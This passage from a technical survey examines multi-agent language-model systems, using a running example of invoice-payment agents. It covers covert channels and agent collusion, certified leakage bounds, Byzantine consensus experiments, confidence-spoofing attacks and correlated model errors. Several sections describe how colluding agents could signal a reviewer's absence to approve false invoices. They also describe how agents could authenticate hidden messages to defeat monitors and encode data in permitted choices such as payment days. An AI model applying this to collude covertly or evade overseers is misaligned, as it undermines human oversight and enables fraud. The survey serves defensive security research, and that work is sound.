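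A single bit can also coordinate an action. Suppose several agents would approve a false invoice if they knew the human reviewer was away. An agent that can see the reviewer's calendar only has to send the others a yes-or-no signal. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to Robert Aumann's 1974 work on correlated equilibria, in which a mediator's brief private recommendations coordinate the players.

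The note also argues that sufficiently capable agents can build covert channels that overseers would find hard to detect or eliminate. If so, a company that uses such agents cannot count on removing every channel, and the argument about single bits applies to any remaining capacity.

### Three conditions, and how far they go

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

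1. The sender is not strategic, so it does not pick out the most damaging fact.
2. The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy measures how many bits it takes, on average, to communicate the answer to a question. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of one bit.

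Schroeder de Witt considers the first condition "effectively free" for an ordinary program, which does not favor a credit score over any other part of the record. But in Lampson's example, a dishonest owner could have written the service to hide the customer's credit score in the cents of the bill. So even for ordinary programs, a leakage bound is not a safe guide to harm when the programmer is hostile. A learned agent, by contrast, might choose the damaging fact itself after reading the data, without any person having planned it.

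Few companies could verify that two agents have too little in common to collude. Agents that run on the same model, as the seven payment agents might, presumably find many of the same things obvious. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on shared conventions, and suggests that overseers pay attention to what agents know in common as well as to who may contact whom. He concedes that it is far from clear what tools could control this shared knowledge.

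The third condition is the easiest to express in numbers, but it is probably too weak as stated. Suppose the service sends a signal about an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and noise makes the signal wrong 11% of the time. The signal carries about half a bit, which is less than the question's entropy of one bit, yet an owner who relies on it is right 89% of the time instead of 50%. Elsewhere the note requires the channel to carry "almost no information" about the damaging fact, which is a safer standard.

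The condition is even stricter for rare events. If the company has a 1% chance of running out of cash, the question has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits. The limit also applies to the total over all messages, so a channel that carries 0.002 bits per message reaches it after about 40 messages.

When an attacker needs many bits to do harm, reducing the channel's capacity works much as Lampson hoped. A thief who obtains only ten bits of a 128-bit secret key must still guess the other 118, which is infeasible. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) similarly distinguishes between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and systems that fail only if information flows out at a high enough rate.

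Moskowitz and Kang had already argued in *Covert Channels* (1994) that capacity alone was not enough to evaluate how vulnerable a system is, and proposed a "small message criterion" as an additional measure. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that measures leaks, already weigh leaks by their value to an attacker. The note's more specific contribution concerns agents that choose for themselves which fact to leak, using shared knowledge that the overseer lacks.

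### Compression and stronger monitors

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that all this is merely compression. On this view, shared knowledge is a codebook the agents already have, which lets them express a great deal in one bit, and classical theory has always allowed senders to use any code. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description of the mechanism but is concerned about how agents choose what to compress. Agents that select a fact for the damage it can do may cause great harm within a small leakage budget.

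The reply works as a warning to people who read a leakage bound as a bound on harm. It does not reveal a mistake in the classical theory, nor does Schroeder de Witt claim it does. The bound covers every possible code, so a careful analyst could always have asked how much harm a single leaked bit might do in the worst case.

Another objection is that greater capability should help both sides, so that as agents get better at hiding messages, monitors get better at finding them. Schroeder de Witt replies that defenders mostly improve at interpreting messages, probing for channels and reducing their capacity, and that colluders can counter each of these. They can disguise what a message means and use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact. They can also authenticate their hidden messages, which defeats an overseer who poses as a fellow colluder to see whether anyone responds.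 The agents' gains, by contrast, directly improve their ability to turn a small signal into coordinated action.

This reply is plausible if the monitor only reads messages. It is weaker if the monitor also changes them because, by the note's own account, no known scheme for hiding messages has general guarantees against such interference. However, Schroeder de Witt cites earlier work in which simple paraphrasing made the agents' messages considerably less useful.

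The reply also gives little weight to how a more capable defender could limit harm directly. The company can withhold the cash balance from agents that don't need it, so those agents can't leak it. It can also require a person to approve every large payment, which makes a signal about the reviewer's absence much less useful. A stronger defender would presumably be better at finding such dangerous facts and actions in advance. This fits the note's recommendation that designers limit harm even where they cannot guarantee confinement.

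Schroeder de Witt argues that capability favours the colluders but gives no formal model, so the claim is a conjecture about future systems. Even if it is wrong, the harm from a small leak need not be small, because a single yes-or-no fact can be damaging.

### What a certified leakage bound promises

Even if a leakage bound does not limit harm by itself, a company may want to know that the bound is correct. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) presents a protocol called CLBC meant to provide that assurance. Agents may write whatever they like, but a message enters the shared record only if a small program, the verifier, accepts it. The verifier accepts a message only if it follows a fixed policy, uses a single standard format, connects correctly to the preceding messages and carries a proof that the permitted procedure produced it.

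The central theorem limits what the accepted messages can reveal about a secret that the colluders want to share:

total leakage ≤ leakage through permitted content + declared residual channels

Both terms on the right are sums over all turns of the conversation. Leakage is the average number of bits that the record reveals about the secret, beyond what the task and the protocol's public random numbers already reveal. The residual channels are those that the verifier does not fully control, such as message timing, tool use and changes to the agents' shared environment.

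Tailor assumes, but does not prove, that the residual budget is large enough. Suppose the company declares 0.02 bits per turn for timing and everything else, which is one bit over fifty turns. If message timing actually carries half a bit per turn, the true total is 25 bits, and the certificate is wrong even though the mathematics is correct. Even if the declared total were right, one bit is enough to reveal a damaging yes-or-no fact, so a correct certificate would not satisfy Schroeder de Witt's third condition.

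The permitted content can leak far more than this. Suppose an agent handles one invoice per turn and may schedule the payment for any of four days, all of which suit the company equally well. If the agent can choose freely and its partner can see the choice, the day chosen for each payment carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Fifty payments carry 100 bits, enough for three ten-digit bank account numbers. Every message follows the policy, so there are no grounds for the verifier to reject any of them.

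Tailor proves a general version of this result. With M equally acceptable plans, colluders who can choose freely among them and recognise each other's choices can communicate at least log₂ M bits per turn. A shorter or stricter message format does not prevent this as long as the choice remains. The remedy is to remove the choice, for example by using public random numbers to select the payment day and having the verifier reject any other day. This does little harm when the plans are equally good, but if one is better for reasons the policy does not capture, the company loses the benefit of the agent's judgement.

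Tailor's tests show the same pattern. With open models, a program that tried to recover the secret from accepted messages did about 35 percentage points better than guessing on planning and negotiation tasks, but only about 2 points better on summaries. In a comparison with simpler defences, checking only the format of messages reduced the advantage from 31.5 points with no checks to zero. The benefit of the proofs is that they tie the accepted messages to the conditions of the theorem, but this comparison does not show that they block more leakage than format checks do.

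The certificate also depends on a trusted component, a verifier that works correctly and that agents cannot bypass. The certified figure does not cover anything colluders exchange outside the record.

The proofs are also slow. With a proof for every message, the median delay was 27.53 seconds per turn, so fifty consecutive turns would take about 23 minutes. If the company allows 60 seconds for each answer, an agent has about 32 seconds left to read the invoice, and more honest agents will miss the deadline.

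Tailor also tested a faster version that requires a proof on only about one turn in six. On the other turns, the median delay was 0.327 milliseconds, and the verifier still ran its other checks. Tailor recommends this version for interactive systems and full proofs for work that can wait. But colluders who have one damaging bit to send need only one turn, and they can wait for a turn without a proof if they can predict when one will come.

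## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents

The theorems on Byzantine agents and network timing apply to agents that follow a protocol exactly. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers instead told language models in ordinary prose to reach agreement and counted how often they did. Other researchers added software that filters or weighs the agents' answers. The attackers in these tests could usually do less than a Byzantine agent can in theory, so failing a test is stronger evidence of how a system would handle Byzantine agents than passing one.

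### Agreement without an attacker

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of four, eight or sixteen agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent starts with a random number. In every round it sends everyone a proposal and a short justification, reads the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is a valid consensus only if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another.

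Of 600 runs without an attacker, 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of sixteen 33.3%.

Ordinary software could solve this problem in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed at the start. Because all the agents receive the same messages, they would all choose the same valid number. The language models had no such rule and had to guess in each round which number the others would choose. Both models are small, so these rates are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The gap between the two sizes suggests that more capable models do better, but two models from one family are weak evidence.

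The wording of the prompt also mattered. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that some participants might be Byzantine, and in 75.4% when it did not. The second prompt, as printed, tells the agents that none of them are Byzantine and that everyone is cooperative, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as leaving out any reference to Byzantine agents. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, so it is unclear how agents would behave if the prompt didn't raise the subject. A company whose agents read invoices from strangers could not honestly tell them that everyone is cooperative.

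### Byzantine agents and the vote to stop

In a second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B. They ran 25 trials with each number of Byzantine agents. A prompt told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. These agents could propose any number and adapt to the discussion, but they could not equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages.

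Even one Byzantine agent greatly reduced the success rate. Most failed runs reached the round limit, and the game rarely stopped on an invalid result, so liveness failed much more often than safety.

The stopping rule probably accounts for some of this. The Byzantine agents' prompt includes advice that voting to continue is usually best. The table shows what happens if they always follow this advice.

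| Byzantine agents | All agents | Meets n ≥ 3f + 1 | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can vote to continue without blocking the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | No, 13 needed | 8 | 0 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round to succeed. They can hold the same valid number for twenty rounds and still fail if one of them keeps voting to continue.

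The high threshold cannot be the whole explanation, however. Suppose the eight honest agents have settled on a number and each independently recognises this in 90% of rounds. All eight would then vote to stop in about 43% of rounds, so a 50-round game would almost certainly end in time. For the game to stall, some agent would have to repeatedly fail to recognise the agreement.

The honest agents' prompt may discourage them from voting to stop. Under one of its rules, all agents must propose the same value to win, although the winning condition further down applies only to honest agents. An agent that takes the first rule literally will never vote to stop while an attacker is proposing a different value. In some runs, the proposals also failed to converge, and the published success rates do not separate these causes.

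The 3f + 1 bound, which four Byzantine agents out of twelve narrowly violate, does not fit this game very well. Because the attackers cannot equivocate, every agent sees the same proposals, and the honest agents could agree by adopting the lowest opening number, however many attackers there were. But no rule could guarantee a *valid* consensus. If nine agents open with nine different numbers and any one of them may be the attacker, whichever number the group picks may be the attacker's. For validity, the classical theorem requires only that honest agents keep their starting value when they all share it.

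### Filters for extreme numbers

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with a fixed number of rounds instead of a vote to stop. The honest agents succeed if they all hold the same number at the end, whoever proposed it. There are fifteen honest agents, which run on a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and see only the proposals from the previous round. The group can also include up to seven Byzantine agents without violating the 3f + 1 bound.

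The honest agents often failed to agree even when the number of attackers was well within that bound. In one set of tests, with ten runs per setting, they agreed in 70% to 90% of runs without attackers, in 20% to 70% with two attackers, and in none with six. Allowing 30 rounds instead of 10 did not reliably help. These games had no vote to stop, so a stopping rule cannot be the only reason language-model agents fail to agree.

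Anand and Pappas then added their filter, which removes the f highest and f lowest numbers and passes the rest to the model. The success rate rose to nearly 100% and stayed there even when the attackers exceeded the bound.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the attackers behaved in a way that the filter handles well. Each was instructed to push towards one end of the range, and none was told about the filter. Suppose eight attackers join the fifteen honest agents, one more than the bound allows, and half of them push in each direction. The filter removes the eight highest and eight lowest numbers, which include all eight of the attackers' numbers, and leaves seven honest numbers near the middle. Each attacker also broadcast a single number per round, whereas the theorem allows attackers to send different numbers to different agents.

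With f set to six, the filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100% over ten runs even when there were no Byzantine agents. Removing twelve of fifteen numbers leaves three from the middle, so there is much less room for disagreement. Part of the filter's benefit therefore seems to come from reducing the honest agents' inconsistency. A company might well want that, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who knew about the filter.

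### Agents that report their own confidence

Most agents exchange answers that, unlike numbers, have no natural order and so cannot be sorted. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a method that weighs answers by confidence. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version prompts each model for a confidence score from 0 to 1. Another uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct.

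The paper claims that the method works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, or 85.7%, far more than the classical limit of two. But the "Byzantine" agents in its tests are weaker models that answer as well as they can and report their confidence as asked. In the version where agents state their confidence, the honest agent runs on GPT-4o-mini and the other six on GPT-3.5-turbo. On a fully connected network, 70% of the individual answers to ten maths problems were correct before the agents exchanged anything. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "Byzantine" agents must have been right about 65% of the time.

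The classifier version raised average accuracy on that network from 14.29%, equivalent to one correct agent in seven, to 100%. But Zheng and colleagues had chosen the ten questions to create a clear gap between the stronger and the weaker model, and reading a model's activations requires access to its internals, which an attacker has no reason to grant. These results show that a group can find its best member if everyone's confidence is measured honestly, not that it can withstand six attackers.

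*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested CP-WBFT with four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker, which replayed poor answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent linked to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. No honest agent could report a higher confidence than the attacker, so most adopted its answers. On one of the sparser networks, accuracy fell only to 37.1%, presumably because fewer agents received the attacker's answers directly.

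### Agents that score one another

The same paper's own scoring method, described earlier, ignores stated confidence. Each agent discards up to F of the answers it scores below its own, then revises its answer. On the common-sense questions, average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the discussion. This average includes the attacker, which was nearly always wrong, so the six honest agents answered about 81% of the questions correctly.

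*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* also tested four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, alongside three attackers. On a set of competition maths problems, the four agents answered everything correctly on their own. Discussion lowered their accuracy to 10% under CP-WBFT and 93% with the new method. A more capable model therefore did not protect CP-WBFT from false confidence.

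The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the attacker mainly lied about its confidence, and the new method ignores stated confidence. The paper did not test an adaptive attacker, which would write wrong answers that other models are likely to score highly. Scoring also requires many model calls. Seven agents that discuss a question for six rounds make 91 calls, compared with seven if each answers once.

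The method guarantees only that any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer, so a kept answer can still be wrong. Suppose a payment agent gives a persuasive case for a false invoice a score of 0.9, its own correct analysis 0.8, and another agent's clumsy but correct analysis 0.6. It can keep the case for the false invoice without violating the guarantee, because 0.9 is above 0.6.

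The paper states the guarantee for every agent, but it seems to hold only if the scoring agent is reliable. An agent that scores its own wrong answer 0.2 discards only answers that score below 0.2. It would keep an attacker's answer that scored 0.3 even if every reliable answer scored 0.9.

DecentLLMs, Jo's system described earlier, uses a separate group of evaluators to score the workers' answers. In its tests, Byzantine workers inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random, and honest evaluators could easily mark down such answers. The test of how many Byzantine evaluators the system can withstand used only one question. With three to six Byzantine evaluators, the system still selected a correct answer, but some honest workers' answers ranked below the Byzantine worker's. The result therefore depends on both the quality of the honest answers and the number of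 attackers.

Jo also reports 71% accuracy on 100 exam questions, against 64% for a two-thirds vote and 50% for a majority vote. No agents voted in this comparison; the paper assumed that a two-thirds vote would accept an answer about a third of the way down the ranking, and that a majority vote would accept one in the middle. With nine workers, these would be the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers. The figures mostly show that the top-ranked answer tends to be better than those below it.

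### Agreement on meaning

Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify that agents agree on their reasons as well as their verdict. Their protocol assumes n ≥ 3f + 1 and converts each agent's answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It certifies a shared meaning if at least 2f + 1 vectors lie within 0.65 radians of one of them.

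Honest agents' free-text answers varied too much for the vector method to work. One in ten honest answers lay more than 0.992 radians from the centre of the honest group. Attacks that kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning lay closer, at a median of 0.58 to 0.85 radians. A filter strict enough to catch these attacks would reject many honest answers. With the threshold set to reject 5% of honest answers, the vector method caught between 0% and 8% of attacks, while a simpler comparison of the words used caught 38% to 80%. Requiring a more rigid answer format reduced the variation among honest agents about twentyfold, to less than the distance the attacks moved an answer.

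Xu and Ounis also found a flaw in their protocol. Suppose five honest agents vote to refuse an invoice, while three honest agents and two Byzantine agents vote to approve it. If the published tie-breaking rule favours approval, the protocol can issue a valid certificate for approval, even though most honest agents rejected it. The paper's theorems still hold because none of them covers this case. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixes the flaw.

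### Random outputs and replicated agents

PBFT requires deterministic participants because it is a form of state machine replication, in which several copies of a program carry out the same commands in the same order. Under the definition in *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025), copies that start identical stay identical, so a copy whose output differs from the others must be faulty. This inference fails for language models because two honest agents given the same invoice may schedule the payment for different days.

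Chu concludes that classical guarantees do not apply to language-model agents, because the theory assumes deterministic and verifiable behaviour, but this conclusion is too broad. The theorems on agreement place no conditions on how an honest agent reaches its initial verdict, and honest agents in Ben-Or's protocol flip coins. If ordinary software runs the protocol, a random verdict from a model is an input like any other. Randomness becomes a problem when the model has to carry out the protocol itself, as in the number games, or when several models have to produce identical results.

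Identical results are often unnecessary because the company can query a model once, have the group agree on the recorded output, and let every copy of the payment software act on that record. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which checks for conflicts between agents working at the same time, treats model outputs as deterministic and partly justifies this by citing systems that replay recorded outputs. It also considers setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero, but this is weaker because the model may still answer the same input differently.

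In *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, He and Yu (2026) suggest changing the definition of a correct participant. An agent would count as correct if its action and reasoning together formed an admissible pair, given the state of the system, the instructions, the evidence and the company's policies. Payment on Tuesday and payment on Thursday could then both be correct. A conventional program is the special case in which only one pair is admissible. In *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), they apply a similar idea to memory. Agents share an unchangeable log of evidence, but the conclusions they draw from it may differ in form.

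This definition fits language models better, but the agents still have to agree on one action. If one agent pays on Tuesday and another on Thursday, each has acted admissibly, but the company has paid twice. He and Yu have a quorum of independent verifiers decide what is admissible, but if the verifiers are also language models, they may share the agents' mistakes.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) counts a model's errors as crash faults, so that it needs only 2f + 1 agents, instead of 3f + 1, to tolerate f faulty ones. But a mistaken agent still votes, unlike a crashed one. If two of five agents may be wrong, a protocol built for crashes can proceed after three answers, two of which may be wrong. Majority voting is safe here only if a trusted program waits for all five answers and the three correct ones match.

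Agents with random outputs can be honest participants in a protocol, but they are not replicas in the classical sense unless something else makes their results identical.

### Late, lost and incomplete messages

The number games, like DecentLLMs, assume a synchronous network that delivers every message. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped, shortened or corrupted messages, or replaced them with old ones, in more than 29,000 runs. Their agents divide up tasks, such as fixing software or finding information on a website, rather than vote.

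In the main experiment, faults reached their target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Some of the runs counted as failures gave the right final answer but lacked the evidence that the task required.

Among failed runs with complete records, none failed silently, meaning they continued without an immediate sign of trouble, when a late message missed its deadline or the final handover of evidence went missing. When a message arrived incomplete but readable, 76.2% of the failures were silent. In the payment example, a lost report would leave an invoice waiting, but a report missing the line "bank details not verified" might lead to the invoice being paid.

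Zhou and colleagues compared three workflows and found that the arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. Among runs with a fault, 53.0% succeeded in the workflow where evidence reached the deciding agent by two routes, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% in the two workflows with a single route. On a matched set of runs, switching to the two-route workflow turned at least 19.3% of failures into successes, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5%.

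The faults were not strategic, however. Most of those in the main experiment affected the final handover of evidence and left the copy on the second route untouched. When the researchers dropped an earlier request instead, the second route made almost no difference, because both routes depended on that request. In a smaller test with faults on every route, all 18 runs failed. An attacker who controlled the network would presumably target both routes.

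*Waggle* (2026) tested a swarm of agents with short random delays and with 10% or 20% of messages lost. The swarm kept most of its performance under short delays and moderate loss, but recovered more slowly from disruptions. According to the paper, these results do not establish robustness to arbitrary schedules, permanent loss of information or adversarial agents.

Xu and Ounis gave Byzantine agents some control over message order by letting them read the honest agents' messages before sending their own. The group then reached a certified result on 64% of tasks, down from 72%. The attackers still could not delay an honest message. None of these experiments reproduces the attack in Fischer and colleagues' proof, in which an adversary keeps a group undecided by choosing which messages to deliver first.

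### Agents that take advantage of delay

Delay can also change what agents choose to do. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents play a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 5 if it defected while the other cooperated. The agents could change their strategy every second, and each change took effect after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The prompts described the delay and asked the agents to maximise their own reward, without suggesting that they exploit the delay.

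Agents cooperated much less with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds than with no delay. The delay lets a defector earn the higher reward until the other agent's retaliation takes effect. One agent interpreted the lack of retaliation as patience and chose to defect. Cooperation partly recovered with delays of 15 or 20 seconds, probably because there was less time for long chains of retaliation. The pattern appeared with both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

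Nishimoto and colleagues ran only ten trials per delay, with two agents that had identical and rather unusual personality settings, so the exact shape of the curve may not hold for other systems. The result still suggests that threat models should not treat timing and incentives as separate assumptions. A protocol that is unprofitable to break when punishment is immediate may become profitable to break if punishment comes ten seconds late. An attacker who slows the network could then give honest agents a reason to deviate without compromising any of them.

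### Conditions that change between check and action

Even if every message arrives on time, the facts an agent relies on may change before it acts. Suppose a payment agent checks that a supplier's account number is correct, and an attacker changes the number in the supplier database before the agent pays. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) introduced a benchmark for studying such flaws in language-model agents, with 66 tasks in settings such as banking and travel. A manual review found a possible flaw in 56 of the tasks. This figure counts opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a combination of defences reduced the rate of flaws in the agents' actual runs from 12% to 8%. The defences rewrote prompts, monitored the system's state and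 merged the check and the action into one tool.

Agents that use a web browser face the same problem within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines cases where a page changes after the agent chooses what to click but before the click takes effect. The review reports that the problem is common across ten open-source browser agents and many real websites.

These experiments concern individual agents, and a group that deliberates before acting leaves a longer gap between reading data and acting on it. In the tests by Jo, reaching a decision took about 221 seconds, which is long enough for an attacker to edit a database entry. All seven payment agents could follow their protocol perfectly and still approve an invoice whose account number was correct when they read it but changed before payment. To prevent the fraud, the agents would have to sign the account number together with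 their verdict, and the payment software would have to send the money to that number rather than look it up again.

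## Experiments on the cost of compromising many agents

A fault bound of two out of seven protects the payment company only if compromising three agents costs an attacker much more than compromising one. Suppose it costs S dollars to find a text that fools an agent and d dollars to deliver the text to each agent. Compromising three agents costs 3(S + d) if each needs its own text, but S + 3d if one text fools them all. With S = $1,000 and d = $1, the attacker pays $3,003 in the first case and $1,003 in the second, which is only $2 more than compromising a single agent.

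Researchers have measured several things that affect this difference, mostly in experiments on single models or on small groups without a fault bound.

### Independent and shared failures

Suppose each payment agent wrongly approves one false invoice in ten. If the agents err independently, the chance that three or more of the seven approve the same false invoice is

1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ − 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.026

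or 2.6%. If all seven run on one model and always err together, the chance is 10%, the same as for one agent working alone.

The relative difference is larger when agents are more accurate. If each agent errs on 1% of false invoices, independent agents exceed the bound on about 0.0034% of false invoices. Agents that always err together exceed it on 1%, nearly 300 times as often.

Most real groups fall in between. Suppose 5% of false invoices mislead all seven agents at once, and the agents err independently on the rest, at a rate that makes each agent wrong on 10% of all false invoices. The bound then fails on about 5.4% of false invoices, almost all of which are the ones that mislead all seven agents.

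John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

### How often different models make the same mistake

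A company that runs its agents on different models may still see shared failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

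Models from the same company, or of similar size, agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. A company that picks the seven best models may therefore be picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. An invoice allows only two verdicts, so two agents that are both wrong about it always agree. The company needs to know how often several agents are wrong about the same invoice.

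*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven families were wrong on the same items. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges.

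Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Seven would be worth about 2.1, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The number of independent votes measures how much information the votes contain, not how many agents an attacker can control, so it cannot replace n in the 3f + 1 formula. But it suggests that a company gains little by adding a sixth or seventh model.

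Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, and a third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most. However, differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, and the panel also had about two effective votes on a different task.

Other kinds of question give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and reported an error correlation of 0.591 between different models and 0.906 between repeated answers from one model. By Kohli's formula, seven agents on different models would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and seven on the same model to about 1.1. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3%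 of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong at once.

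### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

Even careful tests of every pair of agents can miss the risk that many fail together. Suppose three agents each err on half of all invoices, and the first two err independently. If the third errs only when exactly one of the other two does, all three are never wrong together. If it errs only when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on a quarter of invoices. In both cases, no two agents' errors are correlated.

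Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this point and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of 330 competition maths problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The result is based on only 17 problems, and the true rate is lower if the answer key or the grading program was wrong about some of them.

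If all the agents give the same wrong answer, no vote or choice among their answers can correct it. Chen therefore treats the rate at which all the models fail together as a limit on what voting or choosing can achieve.

Nobody designed these questions to fool the models, whereas an attacker can choose which invoice to send. If false invoices resembled Chen's maths problems, about one in nineteen would fool all 67 models. An attacker who could privately test drafts on the same models would need to send only one that worked. Fooling the third agent, or the sixty-seventh, would then take almost no extra effort.

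### How much a mix of models helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. The rate depends on each model's own error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two payment agents each accept 10% of false invoices and their errors are independent, 1% of false invoices are accepted by both. That share rises to about 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to about 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36.

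Gorbett and colleagues found these two correlations by pairing 15 open models within and across families. They read each verdict from the model's internal activations. Mixing families mostly didn't bring the expected benefit. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in pairs from the same family, and 8.9% in pairs from different families. When the activations were read another way, mixing families raised the rate from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from another family may make different mistakes but also more of them, which can cancel the benefit.

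Choosing models by measured diversity seems to work better than choosing them by family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on a very hard exam where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

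A failure to reach a majority may suit the payment company well, because a person can then look at the invoice, which costs much less than paying a false one. A diverse group of agents is therefore probably worth having, but the improvement is too small to justify treating the agents as independent.

### How one false claim spreads

Agents that start with independent opinions may lose that independence once they read one another's messages. Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the first agent in each of six widely used frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the claim, though some of these systems included agents assigned to review the others' work. In frameworks where agents broadcast messages to one another, the claim spread within three steps.

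How far a false claim spread depended heavily on where it was planted. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a claim planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A fault bound counts the coordinator and a worker as one agent each, although compromising the coordinator is far more useful to an attacker.

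Xie and colleagues model the spread in the same way as an infection. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim, its value in the next round is

(1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × (1 − the product of (1 − β × sⱼ) over all agents j that i hears from)

β is the chance that a message from an agent that believes the claim convinces the recipient, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again. For groups without a coordinator, the values that best fitted the experiments were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025.

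With these values and seven fully connected payment agents, one misled agent leads to an average of about 3.2 misled agents after one round (0.975 for the original agent plus 6 × 0.37 for the others). The chance that at least two of the other six adopt the claim in that round is about 72%, so the company's bound of two would probably fail within the first round.

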